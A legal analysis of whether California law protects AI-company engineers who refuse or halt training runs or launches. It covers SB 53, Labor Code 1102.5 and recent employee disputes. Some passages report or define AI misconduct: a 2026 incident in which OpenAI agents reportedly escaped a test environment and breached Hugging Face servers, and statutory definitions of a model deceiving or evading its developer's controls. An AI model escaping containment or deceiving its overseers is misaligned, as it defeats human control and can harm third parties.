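# Whistleblower Protection for Refusing or Halting AI Work

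## How does refusing or halting work differ from reporting it?

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish workers who expose wrongdoing or danger. Legislators wrote most of these laws with speech in mind, such as an accountant telling a regulator about false books or a nurse reporting unsafe staffing. The law is much less settled for workers who refuse to do work that worries them, or who stop it. The difference matters at companies that build advanced AI because some of their engineers' work is hard to undo, such as starting a large training run (the weeks or months of computation in which a model learns from data) or releasing a finished model. An engineer who thinks such a step is dangerous can report it, but whether they can refuse to take it, or prevent it, and still keep their job depends on the country, the US state and the kind of danger.

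### At-will employment and the retaliation claim

In the United States the starting point is at-will employment: either side may end the job at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. An employer needs no good reason to dismiss someone, and a poor one will usually do. Protection therefore takes the form of exceptions. A statute lists certain acts and forbids employers to punish employees for them. Lawyers call the listed acts protected activity, and they call the punishment retaliation, whether it is dismissal, demotion or some other harm. Courts in many states have added an exception of their own, the public-policy claim, for dismissals that offend a clear public policy. (In much of Europe an employer generally has to justify a dismissal in the first place, so the question takes a different form there.)

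Under a system of exceptions, an employee whose act fits none of them has no claim, however good the motive. California, where several leading AI developers have their headquarters, has an exception for refusing to break the law. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide to the state's employment law, lists this refusal as one of four usual situations behind retaliatory-discharge claims, separate from reporting. It gives the example of an employee who refuses to commit perjury for an employer. The guide has no separate category for refusing to do something lawful but dangerous.

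An employee claiming retaliation must show a protected act, a harm, and a causal link between the two. In a current case, Devin Kim, an engineer who joined Elon Musk's AI company xAI in April 2024, sued it and its parent, SpaceX, in June 2026. For the protected act, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by Kim's lawyers, relies on reports Kim made to superiors between December 2024 and September 2025. Kim allegedly warned that xAI's chatbot, Grok, could give usable guidance on bombs and bioweapons, proposed stronger testing for biological risks, and sent the legal department a written report that the model discriminated against certain racial groups.

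Kim was fired on 15 September 2025 and lost company equity that had not yet vested. The claim that this was retaliation rests largely on timing. Kim had briefed Musk on the safety project three days earlier and planned to present it to the company's leadership that same week. Kim's lawyers also say that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, the supervisor who fired Kim, kept changing the reason. This account comes from Kim's side only, as xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story Claims Journal published as *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

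The causal link is often the hardest part to prove, since an employer nearly always has another explanation. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid-robot maker Figure AI, sued over his dismissal in November 2025. Gruendel alleges that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. The stated reason was a "change in direction". A summary by the French law firm DDG describes the short gap between the warnings and the dismissal as central to his claims.

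A refusal changes what the two sides dispute. An employer that fires an engineer for declining to start a training run may readily admit the reason, because the engineer disobeyed an instruction. The harm and its link to the refusal are then clear, so the case depends on the first part of the claim, whether the refusal was a protected act.

### Four acts, from disclosing to halting

Suppose an engineer learns that a model due for release next week did badly on a safety test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. The engineer could respond in four ways, each interfering with the company more than the last.

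Disclosure, the mildest option, means giving information about wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the employer. An engineer might send test results to the compliance office or a regulator, but the release still goes ahead unless someone who receives them decides otherwise. Lawmakers have an obvious reason to protect disclosure, because employees can give regulators information from inside companies that they could not see for themselves. A mistaken report also does fairly little harm, since someone looks into it and finds nothing. That helps explain why many statutes use a standard of reasonable belief, which protects an employee who was wrong if a reasonable person could have believed the same.

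Objecting means telling the people in charge that the release should not happen. An objection often includes information, which makes it a disclosure as well, and most of what Kim describes was both. But the managers may have read the same test results and found them less worrying than the engineer does. In that case the engineer adds a judgement but no information, and a statute that protects disclosing information may not fit the objection well.

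Refusal means declining to carry out a task oneself, as when a manager tells an engineer to push a release and the engineer will not. The engineer is withholding labour that the employer pays for, and following lawful instructions is one of an employee's central duties. To the manager, this looks like insubordination, an ordinary ground for dismissal even in countries without at-will employment. Laws that do protect refusal therefore tend to apply only if the task meets a condition, such as being illegal or putting the worker in immediate physical danger.

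A refusal may not stop the work, since the manager can give it to another engineer. Refusal is therefore a weak safety measure, and the case for protecting it is weak if the aim is to keep the public safe. But for the same reason, the employer loses little by tolerating a refusal, while an employee without protection must either take part in something that seems gravely wrong or lose the job.

A halt stops or blocks work that others would continue. An engineer might end a training run that is already under way, or withhold a signature that a release requires. In doing so, one employee overrides management's decision and binds colleagues who disagree. Mistakes are also more expensive, because an interrupted run leaves costly hardware idle and a late launch may lose customers to a rival. An employer can fairly object that a general right to halt would give every engineer a veto over the business.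 Yet a halt is the only one of the four acts that prevents the harm by itself. A regulator who receives a disclosure the day before a launch is unlikely to act in time.

The line between refusing and halting depends on the company's procedures as much as on what the employee does. An engineer who declines to sign a release form has only refused if any of ten colleagues could sign instead, but has halted the release if the company requires that engineer's signature. The employee's authority to stop the work also matters. Someone whose role includes approving launches is arguably doing their job when they withhold approval. But an employee who stops a training run without authority has probably broken the company's rules on system access, which gives the employer a separate reason to dismiss them.

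### Case A and Case B

A dozen or so laws are easier to compare using one set of facts. An engineer works for a frontier developer, which California's AI safety law, SB 53, defines as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A manager tells the engineer to start a training run or approve a launch.

In Case A, doing so would breach the developer's published safety framework, which describes how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. For example, the company might have promised in the framework to finish a set of tests for dangerous capabilities before any launch, but the tests are only half done.

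In Case B, the instruction breaks no rule. The company has run every test it promised to run, and no statute forbids the launch. But the engineer reasonably believes that launching the model would seriously endanger the public, perhaps after finding a form of misuse that the tests did not cover.

In each case the engineer either refuses the work, which leaves a colleague free to do it, or halts it by withholding a required approval or ending a run that others want to continue.

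Case A is more promising for the engineer, but breaking a safety framework isn't necessarily illegal. The framework is a company's promise about its own conduct, and breaking it is against the law only if a statute makes the promise binding or if the company has misled someone in a way the law forbids.

Case B is harder because so much whistleblower law depends on illegality. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which argues for stronger federal protection, says that state laws, except New York's, mostly protect only reports of legal violations. It adds that federal law generally covers private-sector workers only for specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that most warnings about AI safety fall outside those. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similarly complained in a June 2024 open letter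 that the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Sayidali and colleagues argue that if an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body beforehand, it is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee. Such a warning is a disclosure, the act that whistleblower law protects most readily. An employee who had refused to run the test would have had less legal protection to rely on, and one who had shut it down would have had even less.

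### The disputes at OpenAI in 2026

Two disputes at OpenAI have made the treatment of safety staff a public issue this year. The first concerns Ryan Beiermeister, then vice president of product policy. TechSpot reported that she had opposed "adult mode", a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT that chief executive Sam Altman announced in October 2025. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. Beiermeister denies discriminating against anyone. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and Sayidali and colleagues see this as the problem, because almost nobody in her position could prove that the dismissal was retaliation.

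The second dispute began around 1 October, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. A spokesperson said in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) that the company's investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three disputed this in a joint letter published on 8 October, and each gave a separate account of what OpenAI had told them.

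Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In a post quoted by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, he said OpenAI told him orally that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the reason she heard was her access to an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting work, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. She opened one email by accident and reported it within minutes, according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah that sides with the researchers. Balesni had worked on commitments between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to human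 monitoring. He says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, while the joint letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face incident. By 9 October it had not made its specific reasons public.

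Beiermeister's dispute is about objecting, and the researchers' is about sharing information. Neither side in either dispute describes anyone declining a task or blocking a launch. In one sentence of Kim's lawsuit, the lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight refer to Kim's "protected refusal to participate in violations", but they do not identify any task that Kim refused. They allege that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid testing that EU rules required, until Musk intervened. That misrepresentation might have led to a refusal, but they do not say that anyone told Kim to help with it.

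A refusal claim has arisen at Meta, which develops AI, but it concerns an immigration letter. A manager says the company fired him for refusing to sign it, and the suit centres on a $638 million figure in the draft (Romero, 2026, *Manager says Meta fired him for refusing to sign immigration letter*).

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI developer punishing an employee for refusing or halting AI work. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because companies use arbitration clauses to keep employment disputes private, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, and some have used money to keep employees quiet. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million of vested equity by declining to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down only after press coverage. Refusals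 may also be hidden in other claims. An engineer who refuses will usually have objected first, and a lawyer has good reason to emphasize that complaint over the refusal because the statutes clearly cover complaints.

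## Does California's SB 53 protect anything beyond disclosure?

California's legislature wrote the whistleblower provisions of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, specifically for employees of frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The employee provisions are in the state's Labor Code, where section 1107 contains the definitions and section 1107.1 the protections.

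Those protections cover disclosure only. Neither section has a clause about refusing a task, stopping work or withholding approval. An engineer who is fired for refusing therefore has to argue that the refusal was also a disclosure, and that argument only partly works.

### Who can disclose, and about what

According to the text on FindLaw, a legal database, section 1107.1 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee "for disclosing" certain information. The developer also may not use a rule, policy or contract to prevent the disclosure, so it cannot avoid the section through a confidentiality agreement.

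A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", in the wording of section 1107 on FindLaw. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death, injury or property loss
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
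- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many employees this covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading might cover only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. The institute thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide. An engineer who signs off on a model's safety before launch has a good claim to be covered. An engineer who runs the computing cluster and starts training runs when told to has a weaker claim, but may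 be the person best placed to refuse or halt the work.

A covered employee may disclose that the developer has violated the Act's transparency chapter, which includes a duty on the largest developers to follow their published safety frameworks. The employee may also disclose that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. This second category is new because it doesn't depend on anyone having broken a law.

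The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow, however. It means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
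- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information already public in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A danger to 40 people is too small to qualify. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a cyberattack directed by a human criminal with a model's help doesn't qualify either, however large the damage. Deaths spread over separate incidents may not count.

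The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses one of the two things. Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that whistleblowers would have to show that the risk is foreseeable and material, which she considers a departure from standard whistleblower law. That seems too pessimistic, since an employee who turns out to be wrong can still have had reasonable cause. But the belief has to be about a danger of this size and kind, which is hard to estimate. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball".

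Under SB 53, covered employees may disclose a danger or a violation, and either can exist before anyone is hurt. The same article reports that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. That confuses what employees may disclose with which employees are covered. Most critical safety incidents require actual harm, but that term determines who is covered.

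Section 1107.1 also limits the recipients of the information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, the public, or outside evaluators such as METR, the organisation at the centre of Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI.

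### When a refusal is also a disclosure

The list of recipients includes the employee's own manager, which gives a refusing engineer their best argument. Suppose a manager tells a covered employee to start a training run. The engineer refuses, explaining that the previous model gave usable instructions for making a pathogen and that nobody has fixed the problem. That explanation gives information to a person with authority over the engineer. Section 1107.1 doesn't require a form, a written report or any particular words. If the engineer has reasonable cause to believe that the run poses a catastrophic danger, the explanation looks like a protected disclosure.

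Section 1107 doesn't define "disclosing", so an employer could argue that an employee who tells a manager about test results the manager already knows has disclosed nothing. Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, uses the same verb, and courts would probably interpret it the same way in both sections.

The larger problem is that, under this argument, the law protects only what the engineer said, so the developer could still discipline the engineer for leaving the task undone. A court would separate the two under section 1107.1(g). The employee must first show, on a balance of probabilities, that the protected activity was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons".

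The court has to imagine the same events without the protected activity, which here is the engineer's explanation for refusing. That leaves an engineer who was told to start the run and declined without giving a reason. Many companies would dismiss that engineer, perhaps more readily than one who had explained. If the developer can prove that it would have done so, it wins, even if the warning also irritated the manager.

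Section 1107.1(g) repeats almost word for word the rule that already applies to section 1102.5 claims, and employers have won under that rule. In the California Court of Appeal's *Cynthia Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), a county employee had complained that her duties were below her job grade. Her supervisor recommended ending her promotion during its probationary period, calling her "insubordinate, disrespectful, and dishonest". One of the supervisor's examples was that she had declined a meeting because she didn't think it would be a valuable use of her time. The court held that a legitimate reason was not enough, and the county had to show it would have acted on that reason even if she hadn't complained. It then ruled for the county without a trial.

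A jury reached a similar result when a man named Ververka sued CalVet, the state's veterans agency. It found that his safety reports about a veterans' home had contributed to his dismissal, but that CalVet would have dismissed him anyway, so he lost. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *FEHA Mixed Motive Standard Does Not Apply to Whistleblower Retaliation Cases* discusses the appeal. Both cases show that an employee can make a protected report and still lose because of other conduct, though neither involved a refusal to do dangerous work.

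A refusing engineer would have some replies. Clear and convincing evidence is a demanding standard, and a developer that had let other engineers turn down tasks, or had usually given a warning first, would struggle to meet it. The engineer could also say that the refusal was not "independent" of the disclosure, because both came from the same facts and the same conversation. I would be wary of relying on that, though,

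 because the legislature protected disclosing and left refusing out, so a court could easily treat the two as separate conduct. The more promising reply concerns the word "legitimate". If the task itself would have broken the law, it is hard to see how punishing someone for not doing it could be a legitimate reason. That reply is available in Case A and not in Case B.

Section 1107.1(h) may help a refusing engineer more in the short term because it lets an employee ask a court for a temporary order against the developer before the case is decided. The employee need only show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the court must consider whether retaliation would deter other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order.

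Under a temporary order, the developer can still discipline the employee for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". An engineer's refusal over the same danger they reported is arguably related to the claim, so they might keep their job while the case continues, then lose at trial under the stricter wording of section 1107.1(g). The order could not delay the launch, because it addresses only the retaliation.

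It is also uncertain what an engineer who wins would receive. Section 1107.1 provides for attorney's fees, but Luskin points out that it does not specify back pay or damages. The Institute for Law & AI reads the existing Labor Code remedies, including damages, as applying. It puts the state's penalty at no more than $10,000 per violation, a trivial sum for a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

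### The anonymous internal channel

Section 1107.1(e) requires a large frontier developer, meaning one that has more than $500 million in annual revenue together with its affiliates, to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. Each month, the company must update the employee on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

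None of this lets the employee pause the work. The company doesn't have to suspend it while investigating, or reach a decision before a launch. An engineer who reports a concern on Monday about a release planned for Friday might not get the first update until weeks after the model is public, and the directors might hear of the concern even later.

Anonymity is also of little use to someone who refuses, because a refusal is visible. A manager who receives an anonymous warning about a training run, and then hears an engineer decline to start it, can guess who wrote the warning. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the Act does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. It also notes that an employee who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause has used the channel properly, yet has no retaliation claim under section 1107.1(a) if the company identifies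 and punishes them.

### How the legislature narrowed the bill

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected more people. The March 2025 version covered every employee of a developer, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By July, the bill also covered outside organisations that helped a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk, and their staff, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The July definition of catastrophic risk covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident, but required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. By 2 September, the threshold had fallen to 50, and the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) still described the bill as protecting contractors.

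Amendments dated 5 September removed them. In its analysis for a hearing six days later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its flaws) and auditors would have no protection if they were third parties. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, later told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the reasons for the late amendments. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had worried about bad publicity and the exposure of trade secrets.

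A right to refuse work doesn't seem to have been part of this bargaining. The legislature's analyses of the March, July and two September versions all describe protection for disclosing information, and none mentions a right to refuse or halt work. The trade-secret objection would not have applied to a refusal, since an engineer who declines a task reveals nothing to outsiders. Employers would presumably have objected instead to losing control of the work.

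The expert group that Newsom convened in 2024 described a situation close to Case A. Its report gave the example of a company releasing a model without following its own safety policy, which is dangerous but might break no law. But the group suggested only that protection cover reports about a broader range of activities.

Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required AI companies to be able to shut down a dangerous model completely. Its whistleblower provisions, as the Assembly committee summarises them, let employees report noncompliance to the Labor Commissioner or the Attorney General, but they did not authorise an employee to order the shutdown.

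### The first year in force

No public court decision appears to have interpreted section 1107.1 by early December 2026. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight brought Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI under section 1102.5 and four other legal grounds, not section 1107.1, because xAI dismissed Kim in September 2025, more than three months before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers after the law took effect. If any of them sued under section 1107.1, a court might have to decide who counts as a covered employee, though the case would clarify little about refusal.

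Developers have faced at least one public accusation of breaking the Act's transparency rules. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had done so with the release of its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). No resulting penalty appears to be public, nor does any amendment to the whistleblower sections. Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update the law. A year later, *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) still placed California at the beginning of implementation.

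### Cases A and B under SB 53

In Case A, the developer is about to breach its own safety framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the breach would violate the Act if the developer is one of them. A covered employee who tells a manager about it would then be making a protected disclosure, without having to show a catastrophic danger. Smaller frontier developers have no duty to follow a framework, so their employees would need to point to a different violation or to a catastrophic danger.

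The refusal in Case A has no protection of its own. The engineer can argue that the company had no legitimate reason to punish someone for declining to help it break the law. This argument is reasonably strong, but no court appears to have tested it under section 1107.1. The same argument covers an engineer who withholds a required approval. Ending a training run without authority is riskier, since it probably also breaks the company's access rules.

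In Case B the company has broken no rule, so protection depends on the danger. If the engineer has found that the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and reasonably believes that more than 50 people could die in one attack, section 1107.1 protects telling a manager or the Attorney General. It doesn't protect a warning about a smaller danger or one of another kind. Either way, an engineer who then refuses to launch the model, or blocks the launch, can rely only on the link with the disclosure. The developer would win if it could prove that it would have dismissed anyone who refused or blocked the launch, whatever their reasons.

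## When does California Labor Code section 1102.5 protect a refusal?

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects some refusals as well as disclosures. It applies in every industry, so an engineer can rely on it without being a covered employee under SB 53. It protects a refusal only if the refused work is actually unlawful. An engineer who refuses a task because of a reasonable but mistaken belief that it breaks the law is not protected, even though the same section would protect the engineer for reporting that belief to a manager.

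### Reporting and refusing in the same statute

Subdivision (b), as published on FindLaw, forbids employers from retaliating against an employee for disclosing information to a government agency, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. The protection applies even if reporting is part of the employee's job, as it is for many safety staff. It also applies if the manager already knows about the violation, as the California Supreme Court held in 2023 in a case about a nightclub called Kolla's.

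Subdivision (c) forbids retaliation for "refusing to participate in an activity that would result in a violation" of a statute, rule or regulation. It contains nothing about what the employee believes.

Subdivision (b) also covers an employer that acts against an employee because it believes the employee "may disclose" information. Subdivision (c) has no such wording, so a company that dismisses an engineer because it expects a refusal may not violate it. Section 1102.5 also does not stop employers from acting against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. This exception could leave an engineer who sends test results to a regulator unprotected, but not one who only declines a task.

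An employee who wins under either subdivision can recover damages, and the court may also award attorney's fees. The $10,000 civil penalty goes to the employee. Subdivision (d) forbids a new employer from punishing someone for a protected refusal in a previous job, which could matter in AI, where researchers often move between a few companies.

### Why a reasonable mistake is not enough

The leading decision on subdivision (c) involved Patrick Nejadian, a chief environmental health specialist for Los Angeles County. After a wildfire destroyed homes there, some owners wanted to rebuild and keep their old septic systems. Nejadian thought this would violate the plumbing code and declined to approve it, although he said his director had told him to disregard some of the requirements. His managers approved the projects themselves. Nejadian later sued the county for retaliation, and a jury awarded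 him almost $300,000.

In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), the California Court of Appeal reversed the verdict. The court contrasted the two subdivisions and held that an employee who relies on (c) must show that the activity would actually have broken the law. The employee must identify the specific activity and the statute, rule or regulation it would violate. A judge then decides whether the activity would violate that law. The jury considers whether the employee refused, and whether the refusal contributed to the punishment, only if the judge finds that it would.

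Nejadian had mostly referred to "the Code" without naming a provision. One of the two approvals he identified was for a new spa, and he had no evidence that it would affect the septic system. The code also let officials make an exception for buildings lost to fire, and the court held that Nejadian had to prove it did not apply. His lawyer argued that the other approval breached the county's guidelines on rebuilding after fires. The court replied that guidelines are not statutes, rules or regulations, so subdivision (c) does not protect a refusal to violate them.

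That last point would defeat many refusals at AI companies if SB 53 did not exist, because a safety framework, like the county's guidelines, is not a statute. However, Nejadian refused by withholding approval, and the court did not suggest that this was the wrong kind of act. An engineer who withholds a required signature can therefore argue that subdivision (c) applies. The subdivision's wording fits much less well if the engineer ends a training run that other people are carrying on.

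The stricter rule is defensible because a mistaken refusal, unlike a mistaken report, leaves lawful work undone. But it puts a heavy burden on employees, who must answer a legal question when they refuse and then wait years to learn whether they were right. Nejadian's dispute with his managers began in 2010, and the appeal court ruled in October 2019.

### Later decisions

Federal judges have followed *Nejadian*. Aaron Killgore managed a project for SpecPro, a company preparing an environmental assessment of a US Army Reserve helicopter site in Texas. The Army's project leader told the team to leave out more than a decade of earlier helicopter activity. Killgore told the project leader and his own supervisor that this was illegal, and SpecPro fired him. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Killgore v. SpecPro Professional Services, LLC*, Judge Gabriel Sanchez (2022) revived the claim under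 subdivision (b) but rejected the one under (c) because Killgore had never refused to do the work. He had objected to the assessment but kept working on it until his last day, and he testified that SpecPro fired him before he had a chance to refuse.

An engineer who argues against a launch and then helps with it is in the same position. Under the decision, if Devin Kim's lawyers relied on subdivision (c) for the refusal they mention, they would also have to name the task Kim refused and the law it would have broken.

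SpecPro also argued that Killgore could not have reported a violation because nobody had signed the assessment yet. Sanchez rejected this, noting that it would let an employer avoid liability by firing the whistleblower before completing the illegal act. That part of the ruling concerned disclosure, but subdivision (c) also applies before a violation occurs, since it covers an activity that "would result" in one. An engineer should therefore be able to refuse to take part in a launch before it happens.

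The state's official guidance for trials takes the same position. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2023), a model jury instruction, cites *Nejadian* and leaves the legality of the refused activity to the judge. In refusal cases, the matching verdict form, the council's *CACI No. VF-4602. Whistleblower Protection* (revised May 2024), omits the question about the employee's reasonable belief.

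No published appellate decision appears to have rejected *Nejadian*, and the California Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on the point. Another panel of the Court of Appeal could disagree with *Nejadian*, but California trial courts must follow it until one does.

A December 2025 ruling sharpened the contrast between refusal and disclosure. Manuel Contreras complained to supervisors at Green Thumb Produce that he earned less than colleagues doing similar work, which he thought breached California's Equal Pay Act. He was wrong, because the Act forbids pay differences based on sex, race or ethnicity, and he did not claim that any of these explained his lower pay. The company fired him. According to the National Law Review, a jury awarded him more than $182,000, but the trial judge set aside the verdict on his whistleblower claim. The appeal court restored it. According to Plaintiff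 Magazine's *Prohibited retaliation against whistleblowers* (2026), the court held that someone without legal training can misread a statute and still have reasonable cause to believe that an employer has broken it.

Had Contreras refused to process the payroll because he thought it was illegal, the same mistake would have defeated a claim under subdivision (c).

### Proving that the refusal led to the dismissal

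An employee whose refusal is protected still has to link it to the punishment. Section 1102.6 sets the test, which the California Supreme Court explained in a case brought by Wallen Lawson, who looked after the paint manufacturer PPG's products in Lowe's home improvement stores. Lawson alleged that his supervisor ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades that customers had not requested, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a discount and PPG could avoid buying it back. He made two anonymous complaints to PPG's ethics hotline and told the supervisor that he refused to take part. PPG later fired him, citing poor performance.

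A federal trial judge ruled for PPG because Lawson had not shown that the company's explanation about his performance was a pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), Justice Leondra Kruger wrote that Lawson did not have to show this. Under the two-step test in section 1102.6, which SB 53 copies, an employee can pass the first step even if the employer also had legitimate reasons. The employer then has to prove that it would have done the same for independent reasons.

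The test is much more favorable to an engineer who refuses here than under SB 53, because section 1102.5(c) protects the refusal itself and not only the explanation for it. The court has to ask whether the company would have fired the engineer even if they had carried out the order, so the company can't use the refusal as its independent reason.

The company would need a separate reason, such as a poor performance record or misconduct during the dispute. An engineer who refuses to launch a model and also copies confidential files loses if the company proves that it would have fired the engineer for the copying alone. *Littler's Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law* reports a July 2025 appeal ruling that employers who prove this defence can also avoid paying the employee's attorney's fees.

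### Case A: from a broken promise to a protected refusal

In Case A, a manager tells the engineer to launch a model even though the company has finished only half of the tests it promised in its safety framework. Under *Nejadian*, the engineer has to name a law that the launch would violate.

SB 53 provides one. Section 22757.12(a) of the Business and Professions Code requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The words "comply with" turn the company's own promises into legal duties. The penalty clause, section 22757.15(a), confirms this. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

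If the framework says the company will finish the tests before any launch, launching before they are finished violates the statute. An engineer who declines to carry out the launch is refusing to participate in an activity that would result in a violation, and subdivision (c) protects that refusal. This seems to be the strongest protection California law gives to anyone refusing AI work. However, the argument rests on the wording of two statutes, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

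In its analysis, the Institute for Law & AI treats failure to comply with a framework as a violation of California law that any employee, including those outside the safety team, may report under section 1102.5(b). Whether the law also protects an employee who refuses to take part in the violation depends on subdivision (c).

Subdivision (c) requires a violation, regardless of who has the power to punish it. A developer might object that an employee should not be able to bring the company's compliance before a court, since only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, but the engineer is not asking for the penalty. SB 53 also preserves section 1102.5 and makes its own remedies additional to those in other laws. Its example of a preserved right is about reporting violations, so a developer could argue that legislators had only disclosure in mind. That argument would be hard to win because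 the clause preserves section 1102.5 as a whole.

The argument works better for refusing a launch than for refusing a training run. SB 53 requires the framework to cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, but it doesn't require any particular check before training begins. An engineer who refuses to start a run would need to find a promise about training, such as a commitment to reach a certain level of security first.

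### What could defeat the engineer in Case A

The developer writes its own framework, and vague wording can leave nothing definite to violate. SB 53 requires the company to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including testing and safeguards, but lets the company decide most of the substance. A judge could apply a promise to complete a named set of biological-weapons tests before launch much more easily than a promise to test "as appropriate." A framework might also allow senior managers to approve exceptions. Under *Nejadian*, the engineer would probably have to show that no exception covered the launch, and may have no way of knowing whether anyone had granted one.

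The company can also change its promises. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework. Suppose the company drops the testing requirement on Monday, launches on Tuesday and publishes the new version three weeks later. The engineer could argue that the company must comply with the published framework, so the old promise still applied on Tuesday. The company could reply that the 30-day period implies that changes can take effect before publication. The company's reading fits the wording somewhat better, and if a court accepted it, Case A would become Case B.

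This escape has limits. A manager who orders a launch without the tests has not amended the framework. If the company changes the framework only after the engineer has refused, the engineer can argue that the order was unlawful when the manager gave it. SB 53 also separately forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that told the public it was following the old framework while secretly using a weaker one might therefore violate that rule too.

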